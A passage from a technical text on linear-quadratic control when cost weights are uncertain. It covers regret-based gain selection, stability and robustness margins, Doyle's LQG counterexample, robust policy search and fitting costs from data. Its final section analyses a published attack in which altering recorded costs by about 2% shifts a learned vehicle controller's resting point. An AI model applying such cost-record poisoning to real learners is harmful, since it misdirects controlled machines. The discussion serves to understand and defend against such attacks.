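If nobody can specify the right weights, the designer can compute a controller for each of many weightings and let the people affected choose from the results. The table of design weights above gives such results for a few weightings. A plant manager who has no opinion on Q may still know whether a variance of 1.33 is acceptable and what a squared effort of 0.33 costs.

For LQR, such a sweep can approximate every Pareto-optimal controller. A controller is Pareto optimal if no other controller improves one objective without worsening another. Jadbabaie and colleagues build on a classical result that, under their positivity assumption, a stabilising gain is Pareto optimal exactly when it minimises some weighted sum of the objectives. They prove that, for their finite grid of weights, the error in each objective is at most proportional to the grid spacing.

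Their theorem is too conservative for choosing the spacing in practice, though. For the scalar system with objectives 2x² + u² and x² + 2u², it requires a spacing of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ even if its unspecified constant is 1, whereas the paper's pendulum example uses 0.03. The number of Riccati equations to solve also grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and the paper leaves more selective sampling to future work.

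*Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for this in robotics, and points out that evenly spaced weights often produce a cluster of nearly identical solutions. The method uses the fact that the cost of any fixed solution is linear in the weights. The optimal cost is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. If a solution is optimal for some weights, its cost is tangent to the optimal-cost curve there, and its regret under other weights is the gap between the tangent and the curve.

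Two solutions do worst at the weighting where their tangents cross. The algorithm repeatedly adds the weighting with the largest upper bound on regret, which it finds by linear programming. The method assumes that every objective stays finite, which in the scalar example rules out the end of the sweep where the state has no weight.

### Committing to one gain

Sometimes the designer has to fix the controller before knowing the exact cost function. Suppose R is 1 and the designer knows only that Q lies between 0.1 and 10.

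One option is to minimise the worst-case cost. Raising a weight raises the cost of every policy, so the worst case is always the largest weight in the range. The best gain is therefore the optimal gain for Q = 10, which is -0.916. The same reasoning applies to matrices if the range contains a largest pair Q and R, meaning that subtracting any other pair in the range from it leaves positive semidefinite matrices.

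A serious weakness of this rule is that the gain it chooses depends on how the costs are scaled. Multiplying Q and R by the same factor doesn't change the optimal policy, so the designer could equally well fix Q at 1 and let R range from 0.1 to 10. These are the same preferences in different units, but the largest member is now R = 10 and the gain is -0.270. Minimising the worst-case cost only makes sense if the units have a meaning, for instance if both weights are in euros.

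Another option is to minimise the worst-case regret. For a fixed gain, Botros and colleagues show that regret is a convex function of the true weights, so it is largest at an end of the range, or at a corner if several weights are uncertain. The best gain gives equal regret at the two ends. It is the optimal gain for the Q at which the tangent to the curve of optimal cost against Q is parallel to the straight line joining the curve's ends. Here Q is 2.29 and the gain is -0.753.

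Absolute regret still depends on the units. With Q fixed at 1 and R varying, the balanced gain is -0.417. Dividing the regret by the optimal cost for each weighting removes this dependence, and the gain that minimises the largest percentage regret is -0.497 in either case.

| Rule | Gain | Extra cost if Q = 0.1 | Extra cost if Q = 1 | Extra cost if Q = 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
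| Design for Q = 1 | -0.618 | 52% | 0% | 11% | 1.24 |
| Smallest worst-case cost | -0.916 | 156% | 14% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | -0.753 | 92% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.34 |
| Smallest worst-case percentage | -0.497 | 26% | 3.1% | 26% | 2.79 |

The percentage rule seems the best default when the scale of the cost is arbitrary, as it usually is with hand-tuned weights. If the weights are real prices, absolute regret is the better measure, because a 92% increase in a negligible cost may be acceptable.

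With several states and a finite list of candidate costs, the designer can find all three gains by searching over mixtures of the candidates:

- For the worst-case cost, find the weighted average of the candidate costs that has the highest optimal cost, and design for that average.
- For worst-case regret, do the same after subtracting the weighted average of the candidates' own optimal costs.
- For the worst-case percentage, divide each candidate by its own optimal cost and then proceed as for the worst-case cost.

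Each trial mixture requires solving one Riccati equation, and because the optimal cost is concave in the weights, any local maximum the search finds is also a global maximum. The procedure relies on a minimax theorem, which applies because the state and effort costs that controllers can achieve, together with all larger costs, form a convex set. Unlike an ordinary optimal gain, the resulting gain may depend on the noise covariance W, because W determines how much each direction of the state contributes to the comparison.

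The designer should average the costs rather than the gains, because the average of two stabilising gains may not stabilise the loop. Fazel and colleagues give an example with three states and three inputs, in which each of two gains brings the state to zero within three steps when there is no noise. The average of these gains gives a closed loop with an eigenvalue of 2.24, so the state more than doubles at each step. Averaging admissible weights cannot cause this, because the designer solves a new Riccati equation for the averaged cost, which gives a stabilising gain.

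Worst-case regret also depends on which controllers are included in the comparison. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines regret relative to a menu of options for this reason. Suppose the actuator in the example cannot deliver a gain stronger than -0.8. The earlier choice of -0.753 is still available, but the best achievable cost for Q = 10 is now higher, so the regret for Q = 10 is smaller. The balanced gain shifts to -0.724. Before computing regret, a designer should therefore exclude controllers that nobody could build.

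Most of the loss in the table comes from using a single gain for a hundredfold range. If an operator can choose between two stored gains, -0.373 and -0.687, once the weight becomes clear, the worst percentage falls from 26% to about 6.4%. Each gain then covers about half the range on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the worst regret roughly fourfold because regret is quadratic.

Asking the user questions can also narrow the range of costs. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) chooses two robot paths to show a user by looking for two sets of weights that both fit the earlier answers but whose optimal paths perform badly under each other's weights. The user's answer helps to distinguish between weights whose differences affect performance. The search is a difficult non-convex problem, so the method uses a sample of weights and computes their optimal paths in advance.

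The remaining regret can be small even if the weights inferred from the questions are wrong. In the scalar example, a controller within 0.05% of the optimum may come from a weight that is 10% wrong. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) warns that a regret bound for one set of feasible policies generally does not carry over to another, so the weight would need checking again before being used to design a controller for a different system.

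Control theorists also use the term "regret-optimal" for problems in which the cost is known. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) and *Regret-Optimal Linear-Quadratic Control under Distributional Drift* (2026) protect against an unknown noise distribution but keep the cost fixed, so their controllers do not protect against a wrong Q.

If the true cost is revealed during operation, the designer doesn't have to commit to one gain in advance. *Online Linear Quadratic Control* (Cohen, Hasidim and colleagues, 2018) studies a controller that is given A and B but receives each step's Q and R only after acting. These weights may change at every step, within a fixed limit on their size. The controller's regret is its total cost minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, chosen from a class of policies with a guaranteed degree of stability.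 This setting suits a plant whose energy price changes hourly. It doesn't help if the weights stand for a preference that nobody reports, because the controller then receives no cost information to learn from.

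## Checking stability and the margin left for model error

The regret formulas assume that the controller in use stabilises the loop. A controller designed with the wrong cost but the right model almost always does, and the exceptions are easy to test for. Errors in the model are more dangerous, and a wrong cost can reduce how much model error the loop tolerates.

### Why a wrong cost still gives a stable loop

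Let Q and R be the design weights, however wrong, and let P and K be the solution computed from them. The closed-loop form of the Riccati equation can be rearranged as

P - L'PL = Q + K'RK.

Suppose that L has an eigenvalue λ of magnitude 1 or more, with eigenvector v. Multiplying by v on the right and by its conjugate transpose v* on the left gives

(1 - |λ|²) v*Pv = v*Qv + (Kv)*R(Kv).

The left side cannot be positive and the right side cannot be negative, so both are zero. Qv must then be zero, and so must Kv, because R is positive definite. The controller therefore does not react to v, and Av = λv. So the loop can be unstable only if the system has a mode that does not die out by itself and that the design cost does not penalise. Either a positive definite Q or detectability rules this out. Chen and Tomizuka prove stability from the same equation in *Discrete-time Linear Quadratic Optimal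 Control*.

The stability argument does not use the true cost, so the loop will be stable even if the designer's weights are wrong by a factor of a thousand. The controller may still perform poorly under the true cost.

The argument depends on A and B, because L must describe the real loop. Suppose the designer computes K = -0.618 for A = 1, but the real system has A = 1.7. Then L is 1.08 and the state diverges, even though the cost is exactly right.

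### Zero weights, discounting and negative weights

The first exception is a weight of exactly zero on an unstable mode. For example, if A = 2 and B = R = 1, the state doubles at every step without control.

| Design Q | K | L | Optimal average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.618 | 0.382 | 4.236 |
| 0.01 | -1.502 | 0.498 | 3.013 |
| 0.0001 | -1.500 | 0.500 | 3.000 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

As in the earlier case with A = 1.2, any positive Q forces the controller to stabilise the system, and the minimum effort cost of doing so is 3 per step. At Q = 0, the best policy is to do nothing. Chen and Tomizuka use this system with Q = 0 to show why stability requires detectability.

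The earlier rows give no sign of the jump in the last one, because L settles at 0.5, well below 1, instead of rising gradually towards 1 as it does when A is 1.

At Q = 0 the Riccati equation reduces to P = 4P/(1 + P), which has two solutions. P = 0 is the true optimum, and P = 3 gives K = -1.5, the lowest-cost gain that keeps the state bounded. Backward recursion stays at P = 0 if it starts there, but converges to P = 3 from any positive final cost. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) deliberately uses the stabilising solution, setting Q = 0 and R = 1 for a magnetic levitation rig and calling the result "expensive control". Two programs can therefore return different gains for the same weights, so the designer should compute L rather than assume the solver chose the stabilising solution.

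With several states, a zero weight is harmless if the mode affects the cost some other way. The cart from the earlier sections needs no penalty on velocity, because a moving cart soon changes its position. But without a penalty on position, L has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and noise makes the position wander without limit. A fitting method that sets small weights to zero can produce such a cost.

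The second exception is discounting, which can destabilise a loop even when the weights are positive, as in the earlier example with A = 1.1. Another example has A = 1.05, B = R = 1 and β = 0.9. With Q = 1, the optimal discounted gain gives L = 0.42. With Q = 0.0001, it gives L = 1.04, and the state doubles about every 16 steps. Without discounting, Q = 0.0001 would give L = 0.95.

For one state, the boundary has a simple formula. With A above 1 and B = R = 1, L equals A/(1 + βP), and setting L to 1 in the discounted Riccati equation gives

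Q = (A - 1)(1 - βA)/β.

In the example, the boundary is 0.0031, and any smaller weight makes the loop unstable. If βA is 1 or more, the boundary is at or below zero and every positive weight stabilises the system. For A = 1.05, this requires a discount factor of at least 0.953. The designer may not know the true Q well enough to rule out a value below the boundary, but can usually choose β. With several states, the discounted optimum guarantees only that the eigenvalues of L are smaller than 1/√β in magnitude, which is 1.054 here, so the designer has to compute them to check stability.

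The third exception arises when someone fits Q to data. If the true weight is 0.05 and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of fits give a negative number. With A = B = R = 1, no negative weight gives a usable solution. The controller could move the state away from zero at a finite cost and keep it there with no further input. Every later step would then add a negative cost, so the total has no minimum.

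A short planning horizon can hide this. With Q = -0.1 and no final cost, the backward recursion runs through -0.1, -0.21, -0.37, -0.68 and -2.24. R + B'PB is positive in the first five steps, so each has a minimum. At the sixth step it is 1 - 2.24 = -1.24, and larger inputs lower the cost without limit. A controller that plans five steps ahead will therefore run, but adding a sixth step leaves it with no optimal plan.

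In other systems a negative weight can go unnoticed. With A = 2 and Q = -0.5, holding the state at x requires an input of -x, and the input cost of x² exceeds the reward of 0.5x². The Riccati equation has a stabilising solution, with K = -1.39 and L = 0.61. This gain is the best among stabilising policies, although letting the state grow without bound would earn an unlimited reward. For one state with B = R = 1, a stabilising solution exists when Q is above -(|A| - 1)², so a system with A near 1 tolerates only a slightly negative Q.

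The common repair for negative eigenvalues of Q is to set them to zero. This can turn the third exception into the first by removing the only penalty on a mode that does not die out. In an undiscounted problem, a small positive floor on the eigenvalues avoids this, but the floor then determines the gain, so the designer should choose it as carefully as any other weight.

### The classical margins

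All of these checks assume that A and B are correct. To measure how wrong they can be, engineers find the range of factors m by which the input can be multiplied while the loop stays stable. This range is the gain margin. The phase margin is the largest phase shift at the input, in either direction, for which the loop stays stable. It matters because delays and unmodelled actuator dynamics shift the phase.

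For LQR in continuous time, where dx/dt = Ax + Bu, these margins have guaranteed minimum values. The gain is K = -R^(-1)B'P, where P solves

A'P + PA + Q - PBR^(-1)B'P = 0.

If the system has one input and its real effect is mB, the rate of change of x'Px is

-x'[Q + (2m - 1)K'RK]x.

If Q is positive definite, this is negative for every m ≥ 1/2, so x'Px keeps falling and the loop is stable. The loop therefore stays stable as long as the real input has at least half the modelled effect.

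The phase margin comes from an inequality that Kalman proved. Let ℓ(jω) be the loop's frequency response, meaning the complex number by which a sinusoidal signal of frequency ω is multiplied on one trip around the loop, leaving out the minus sign of the feedback. A perturbation brings the loop to the edge of instability when it moves this response to -1. For an LQR loop,

|1 + ℓ(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency,

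so the response always stays at least one unit away from -1. A pure phase shift can only cause trouble where ℓ has magnitude 1. There both ℓ and -1 lie on the unit circle, and two points on that circle that are at least one unit apart are separated by at least 60 degrees.

These guarantees hold for any choice of weights, which makes them attractive when the cost function may be wrong. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on them for an aircraft controller designed separately at many flight conditions. A rival method, backstepping, has equally large margins at the gains the paper tests, but the LQR margins are guaranteed at every design point.

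*Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* extends the claim to arbitrary weighting matrices, although its derivation assumes R is a multiple of the identity. With several inputs, the guarantee depends on the form of R. In *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) prove it for simultaneous gain changes or simultaneous phase changes in all inputs when R is diagonal. They then construct a two-input regulator with a non-diagonal R and show that the regulator's margin can be made arbitrarily small.

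After a change of coordinates, the plant becomes two identical, uncoupled systems, each with its own input, so the cost alone makes the loop fragile. In one version, the state cost is (x1 - 1000x2)² + x2² and R also couples the inputs. The optimal loop becomes unstable if the real effect of the second input is 0.8% higher than modelled. The weights are positive definite and the loop is stable under the exact model, so none of the earlier checks would reveal the problem. Large off-diagonal entries are therefore a warning sign when R is fitted to data.

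Cross terms between state and input in the cost can also remove the guarantee. MIT's version explicitly excludes them, and *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) notes that results for costs with cross terms are generally weaker. As we saw in the inverse problem, even a gain that barely stabilises the loop is optimal for some cost with cross terms.

Two further limits apply even with a diagonal R. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that real hardware's frequency response falls off faster at high frequencies than the ideal LQR loop allows, so it must come within one unit of -1 somewhere. Checking one loop at a time can also miss a weakness that involves several. In their two-input example, which uses simple feedback without optimisation, each loop on its own tolerates any increase in gain, yet a stray coupling of about 0.08 from the first state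 into the second input destabilises the system. An LQR design with R equal to the identity and similar closed-loop speeds removes this weakness.

The guarantee also covers only errors at the input. In *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"*, Holmberg discusses an example by Zhang and Fu in which a particular choice of cost leaves an arbitrarily small margin for variations in the plant itself. He accepts the example but shows that Zhang and Fu's proposed remedy, a dynamic controller, doesn't stabilise even the unperturbed system.

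The discrete-time scalar example shows how a wrong cost can reduce this kind of tolerance. If the designer sets Q to 0.01 instead of 1, the gain is -0.095. If A is really 1.1 and not 1, this gain makes L = 1.005 and the state diverges, whereas the gain for the correct cost would give L = 0.48. This happens even though, with A = 1, the low gain keeps the system stable for an input up to 21 times as strong as modelled.

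### Weaker margins in discrete time

A sampled controller cannot correct an overreaction until the next step, so too strong an input can destabilise it. Shaked (1986), in *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator*, derived margins that depend on the system's own matrices instead of universal constants. For one input, Chen and Tomizuka give them in terms of

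s = √(R/(R + B'PB)).

The loop is stable for every m between 1/(1 + s) and 1/(1 - s), and the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(s/2). In the scalar example with A = B = Q = R = 1, s is 0.618, so the loop is guaranteed to be stable for m between 0.618 and 2.618, with a phase margin of at least 36 degrees. The exact stable range for m is wider, from 0 to 3.236.

With A = 2, the guaranteed and exact ranges depend on the design weight as follows.

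| Design Q | Guaranteed range of m | Exact range of m |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.667 to 2 | 0.667 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.696 to 1.776 | 0.618 to 1.854 |
| 100 | 0.911 to 1.108 | 0.505 to 1.514 |

The guaranteed range matches the exact range for very small weights but is far too cautious for large ones. In the exact range, overstating Q leaves less room for an input stronger than modelled and more room for a weaker one. So a wrong Q has a moderate effect here as long as the controller observes the state.

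The plant affects the stability margin more than the cost weights do. For a one-state system with A above 1 and a state weight close to zero, the loop stays stable exactly when the gain is multiplied by a factor between A/(A + 1) and A/(A - 1). At A = 10 this range is only 0.91 to 1.11, and no choice of weights widens it much. At A = 1.05 it is 0.51 to 21. Sampling an unstable system more often brings A closer to 1, and the range then approaches the continuous-time guarantee of one half to infinity.

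Because of this difference, a remedy that works in continuous time can fail in discrete time. According to MIT, multiplying a continuous-time LQR gain by h, with h above one half, gives a phase margin of more than arccos(1/(2h)). For the levitation rig, tripling the expensive-control gain raises the margin to slightly more than 80 degrees. Tripling the corresponding gain for the discrete system with A = 2 would give L = 2 - 4.5 = -2.5, which is highly unstable.

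### Doyle's counterexample

LQR guarantees good stability margins, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this guarantee is lost when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

His example is in continuous time and has two states, one input and one sensor:

dx1/dt = x1 + x2 + w,

dx2/dt = x2 + u + w,

y = x1 + v.

The same noise w, with intensity σ, enters both states, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The stage cost is q(x1 + x2)² + u². By separation, the controller and the filter can be computed independently, and here their formulas mirror each other. The control gain is K = -f[1, 1] and the filter gain is G = d[1; 1], with

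f = 2 + √(4 + q), d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now let the input's real effect be m while the filter continues to assume that it is 1. The plant and the filter together have four states, and their characteristic polynomial, whose roots must all have negative real parts, is

s⁴ + (f + d - 4)s³ + (fd - 2f - 2d + 6)s² + [f + d - 4 + 2(m - 1)fd]s + [1 - (m - 1)fd].

Stability requires every coefficient to be positive. The last two depend on m, and they give

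1 - (f + d - 4)/(2fd) < m < 1 + 1/(fd).

Raising q increases f, and raising σ increases d. When f and d are both large, the two limits approach 1, so an arbitrarily small gain error in either direction destabilises the loop. The formula's upper limit is exact for the cases below, but its lower limit is only a necessary condition, and the full stability test gives a lower limit somewhat closer to 1.

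We isolate the effect of the cost by fixing the true weight at q = 1 and the noise intensity at σ = 1, and changing only the design weight.

| Design q | Extra true cost with the exact model | Range of m that keeps the loop stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.915 to 1.041 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.908 to 1.019 |
| 10,000 | 1,070% | 0.904 to 1.002 |

With the exact model, the loop is stable in every row, and a tenfold error in the weight raises the cost by only 7%. But if the real input is 5% stronger than the model assumes, the controller designed for q = 10 makes the loop unstable, while the one designed for q = 1 keeps it stable. Neither the size of the regret nor a stability check on the design model would have predicted this.

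Lowering the weight doesn't make the design robust. Because f and d are always above 4, the loop is unstable whenever the input is more than 6.25% too strong, whatever q and σ are. If q and σ both rise to 10,000, the stable range of m narrows to between 0.990 and 1.0001. If the state were observed, the same control gain would keep the loop stable for any m above 2/f, which is 0.47 at q = 1, with no upper limit.

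The filter causes the loss of margin because it predicts how the state will respond to each input. If the real input has a different effect, the prediction error depends on the controller's own actions, and the control law then uses the wrong estimate. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the LQR margins still hold at a point inside the LQG controller, where they are of little use. At the physical input, the margins hold only if the filter uses the correct model of the changed plant.

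In Doyle's example, small control weights and large assumed noise both make the loop more fragile, although he noted that control folklore had recommended them as ways to improve a loop. He added that stable plants can be affected too, and he advised testing the margins of each design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter design, which is consistent with the example because the effect of the noise depends on where it enters.

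Suppose the designer computes the filter as if the noise entered only through the input, with an intensity of a million, and keeps q = 1. The loop then stays stable for values of m from about 0.52 to 6.05, close to what LQR achieves. This technique, known as loop transfer recovery, works by making the filter rely much less on its prediction of the input's effect. The expected cost is higher because the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise.

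Despite this fragility, similar plants do have similar optimal controllers in a certain sense. *On Plant and LQG Controller Continuity Questions* (De Bruyne, Anderson and Gevers, 1998) shows that a small change in the plant leads to a small change in the optimal LQG controller if changes are measured by the H2 norm, which averages over frequencies. Under the H-infinity norm, which takes the worst frequency, this can fail unless an extra condition holds, such as a limit on the plant's order. The paper also shows that applying the controller designed for a nearby plant raises the cost only slightly when the difference between the plants is small in the H2 norm.

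De Bruyne and colleagues consider only plants that the existing controller already stabilises. In Doyle's example with q = 10,000 and σ = 1, a plant with 0.3% more gain is outside that set. Continuity therefore implies that a small enough error is harmless, but the designer still has to compute how small. De Bruyne and colleagues also describe families of plant and noise models that share one optimal LQG controller, so two models that lead to the same controller may still differ.

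### Policy search finds fragile controllers too

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a learner that never builds a model avoids the weakness that comes from relying on one. They used Doyle's example, sampled every 0.1 seconds, with the state weight and noise intensity both set to 1,000. Their policy had two internal states and four adjustable parameters, enough to represent the optimal LQG controller. They tuned the parameters by gradient ascent on the expected reward, the negative of the cost, taking 100 steps from each of 30,000 random starting points.

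They measured robustness with the disk margin as well as the classical margins. A symmetric disk margin of m_d guarantees stability for every combined change in gain and phase that lies inside a disk in the complex plane whose diameter runs from 1/m_d to m_d. It is usually more conservative than the classical margins because it covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. In an example from *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020), a loop tolerates a gain increase by a factor of 3.6 or a phase shift of 29.1 degrees, but the disk margin guarantees only a factor of 1.59 or a shift of 25.8 degrees.

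| | Optimal LQG controller | Best policy from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Range of gain factors | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070 degrees | 0.331 degrees |
| Disk margin | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

The search found a policy whose cost is 8.3% higher than the optimal controller's. This policy is slightly less fragile, but an input that is 1.1% too strong still makes the system unstable. Sampling error cannot explain this fragility, because Venkataraman and Seiler computed the rewards and gradients exactly from the model to represent unlimited simulation. The objective includes only cost on the training plant, not stability on a slightly different one. A controller trained in simulation may therefore fail on the real machine, and one trained on a particular robot may fail on another from the same production line.

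In this example, increasing the process noise during training makes the margins smaller. A model error changes how the loop responds to its own inputs, whereas noise pushes the state from outside. So Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiply the input during training by 1 + δ, where δ is drawn at random between -b and b, and average the reward over these draws. They tried values of b up to 0.4, with 20 runs at each level. Larger perturbations gave larger disk margins but higher costs, so b can be used to trade performance for robustness.

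This should work because a policy that is unstable for some range of input gains covered by the draws has an infinite average cost over an endless run. A policy whose exact average cost is finite must therefore tolerate almost every gain error between -b and b. Real training uses finite runs and a limited number of draws, so it can miss an instability that grows slowly or occurs only in a narrow range of gains. It also tests only gain errors, so delays and unmodelled dynamics need a separate check. Venkataraman and Seiler present the method as a numerical finding and leave its theory to future work.

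They also considered changing the reward. Lowering the state weight improves robustness in Doyle's example, but they warn that the weights can have counterintuitive effects in more complicated systems. Perturbing the input changes the margin more directly.

Their second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, is stable without control. The optimal LQG controller has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of only 1.0091. They trained a smaller policy, which cannot represent the optimal controller, 25 times without perturbations. The costs ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085 and the disk margins from 1.0131 to 1.31, so some policies were far more robust than others with nearly the same cost. Someone who has trained several acceptable controllers can compute or measure their margins and use them to choose among the controllers with little extra work.

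## Judging a controller learned from cost data

The calculations so far assume that the size of the error in the weights is known, but for a learned controller it rarely is. The weights are estimated from data, and their error depends on which states and inputs the data cover and how accurately the costs were recorded.

### Fitting the dynamics and the cost

The simplest learner takes records of the state, input, cost and next state. It first chooses A and B to minimise the squared error in predicting the next state. It then uses least squares again to regress the recorded cost on the squares and products of the state variables, the squares and products of the inputs, and a constant. Huang and Zhu, who call this a batch learner, also include the state variables, so the fitted cost can have a linear term. Finally, the learner solves the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact.

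Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, extend this approach to a hidden state and prove that it finds a near-optimal controller from a finite amount of data. Their learner applies random inputs and fits a quadratic function of recent measurements and inputs to the total cost over the next few steps. Factorising that function gives an estimate of the state. In the standard LQG problem, a wrong Q does not affect the Kalman filter. Here the cost records also determine the estimator, so a faulty cost meter can distort both the estimator and the controller.

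The learner then sets any negative eigenvalues of the fitted Q to zero. This can be dangerous when a mode drifts, but it is safe here because Tian and colleagues assume the system is stable without control.

In the scalar example, how much errors in the cost records affect the fitted gain depends on the amount of exploration. Suppose that A and B are known and the plant runs with u = -0.618x plus random exploration. Each of 1,000 cost records contains an independent error with standard deviation 1, and the fit includes a constant. If the exploration also has standard deviation 1, the fitted gain has a standard error of 0.004, and the expected regret is 0.002% of the optimal cost. If the exploration has standard deviation 0.1, the standard error rises to 0.055 and the expected regret to about 0.6%. At 0.01, the fit is useless because the standard error of the difference between Q and R is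 3.3, more than three times either weight.

While it lasts, exploration adds 2.618 times its variance to the average cost, by the formula (u - Kx)'M(u - Kx). This is 162% of the optimum for the strongest level and 1.6% for the middle one. But the middle level needs about 240 times as many records for the same accuracy, so it adds more cost in total. If the plant can tolerate strong exploration, a short period of it therefore adds less cost here than a long period of gentle exploration.

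More data doesn't help when the regression has the wrong form. Suppose the meter logs each input together with the cost of the next state, x(t+1)² + u(t)². Jin and colleagues define their stage cost this way, and the definition itself is harmless because it differs from the current-state version only by a telescoping term. In terms of the current state, however, the logged cost is x² + 2xu + 2u² plus noise and a constant. A regression without a cross term has to fit 2xu using only the weights on x² and u². With exploration of standard deviation 1, it returns Q = 0.16 and R = 0.96 however many records it has. The resulting gain is -0.333, which raises the control cost 24% above the optimum. A regression with the cross term recovers the optimal gain of -0.618.

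### Records from a single control law

The cost regression has a unique solution only if no column of its data matrix is a linear combination of the others. For n states and m inputs, Huang and Zhu's version has n(n+1)/2 columns for the state products, m(m+1)/2 for the input products, n for the linear term and one for the constant. Six states and three inputs give 34 columns, and cross terms between states and inputs would add 18.

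Fitting the dynamics requires less than fitting the cost. According to *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (2026), sufficiently rich inputs ensure the excitation needed to fit the dynamics. But inputs rich enough to identify A and B may not identify the cost. For instance, an input that switches at random between -1 and 1 can be used to estimate B, but its square is always 1. The regression therefore cannot separate the cost of effort from the constant term, and R stays unknown.

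Ordinary operating logs have a more serious defect. If u = Kx throughout, the stage cost is

x'Qx + u'Ru = x'(Q + K'RK)x,

so the records identify only the sum Q + K'RK. Any change ΔR in the control weight fits equally well if Q changes by -K'ΔR K. With three inputs, R has six free entries, so six dimensions of the cost remain undetermined. The dynamics have the same problem, since the next state reveals only L = A + BK and not A and B separately.

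These logs are still enough to evaluate the current controller. They supply Q + K'RK and L, and the closed-loop form of the Riccati equation requires only these to compute the cost-to-go. *The Role of Identification in Data-driven Policy Iteration* (2024) uses the equation to do this. But we cannot tell from the logs whether a different gain would do better.

In the scalar example, where this sum is Q + 0.382R, the pair Q = 0.236 and R = 3 reproduces every recorded cost. The optimal gain for this pair is -0.244, which raises the state variance to 2.33 and the true cost from 1.618 to 2.47, an increase of 53%.

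When several solutions fit equally well, many standard least-squares routines choose the one with the smallest norm, and they may do so without warning. Here that solution is Q = 1.21 and R = 0.46, which gives a gain of -0.772 and a true cost only 4% above the optimum. This result depends on the units. If the logs record the input in units ten times smaller, the same routine chooses weights equivalent to Q = 0.0009 and R = 3.6 in the original units. The fit is still perfect, but the gain is -0.016 and the true cost is about 19 times the optimum.

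Adding a little noise to the input removes the exact ambiguity between Q and R, but the fit remains sensitive to small errors in the recorded costs. With input noise of standard deviation 0.01, the costs computed from Q = 0.236 and R = 3 differ from the true costs by about 1% in root mean square, so a 1% error in the recorded costs can triple the fitted R. The condition number of the regression is therefore more informative than its rank.

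Another remedy is to run a second control law. If the plant runs part of the time with K = -0.4, those records give Q + 0.16R, and the two sums determine both weights. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* relies on similar variation to separate A from B. Over a finite horizon, the optimal gain changes as the end approaches, and one of the paper's three diagnostic indices measures that change. The index is zero for a constant gain, and the error bounds worsen rapidly as the index approaches zero.

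### A small change in the right direction

Accidental errors push the fitted weights in no particular direction, but someone who falsifies the records can choose the direction, as in Huang and Zhu's attack on a simulated vehicle, mentioned earlier.

The vehicle's state consists of three positions and three velocities. The true stage cost is the sum of their squares plus half the squared control effort, so the optimal controller steers the vehicle to the origin. The batch learner receives 400 records collected under uniformly random inputs. With clean cost data, it fits the cost exactly, so its gain differs from the optimal one only because of errors in its estimates of A and B. For example, the learned gain on the first position is -0.5613 instead of -0.5316.

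The attacker then changes the recorded costs by 2.296% (the norm of the change divided by the norm of the costs). All 18 entries of the learned gain stay the same to the four decimals printed. Only the constant offset moves, from practically zero to (0.581, -0.038, -0.531), and the vehicle settles close to (1, 0, -1) instead of the origin. If the noise variance is 0.01, the true cost averages about 1 per step around the origin and about 3 around the new resting point.

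The percentage is small partly because the data come from random inputs, which carry the vehicle well away from the origin. Squared terms dominate the cost there, and the root-mean-square recorded cost is 4.8. The linear term that moves the target matters most near the origin, where the controller will operate.

The direction of the change matters too, because each unconstrained least-squares coefficient is a weighted sum of the recorded costs. For a given total size of error, the coefficient moves furthest when the errors are proportional to those weights. Independent random errors of the same total size typically move it only 1/√400, or one twentieth, as far with 400 records, and 1/200 as far with 40,000. Collecting more data therefore reduces the effect of random errors, but does not protect against an attacker who can alter the whole dataset by the same percentage.

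This result is compatible with Huang and Zhu's theorem that the policy changes at most in proportion to a small change in the cost parameters. The 2.296% is a change in the records, and as the 1% example above shows, a small change in records can correspond to a large change in parameters. Huang and Zhu do not report the batch learner's altered parameters, so its result cannot be compared with the bound.

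They do print the altered parameters for a second learner, which works online. It estimates the long-run cost of each combination of state and input and repeatedly improves its policy. The attacker's changes to the cost add up to 1.81 in norm, of which 1.09 is in the state weight, 0.42 in the control weight and 0.31 in the linear term. The original norms are 2.45, 0.87 and zero, so the two weight matrices change by almost half. (Two printed entries, -1.6084 and 2.095, are evidently misprints for -0.1608 and 0.2095, since only the smaller numbers give the stated total.)

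The target offset has norm 0.75, or about 0.41 per unit of parameter change, which is consistent with a linear bound. The theorem does not cover a change this large, because it requires the control weight to change by at most 0.25 in spectral norm and the attack changes it by 0.42.

Such large changes to the weights do not change the gain because they combine scaling with an added telescoping term, and neither affects it. Along the direction (1, 0, -1), the altered weights are 16% of the true ones plus the telescoping term. The lower weights also make the target easier to move. With the true weights, the attacker would need a linear term of norm 1.89 instead of 0.31 to produce the same offset.

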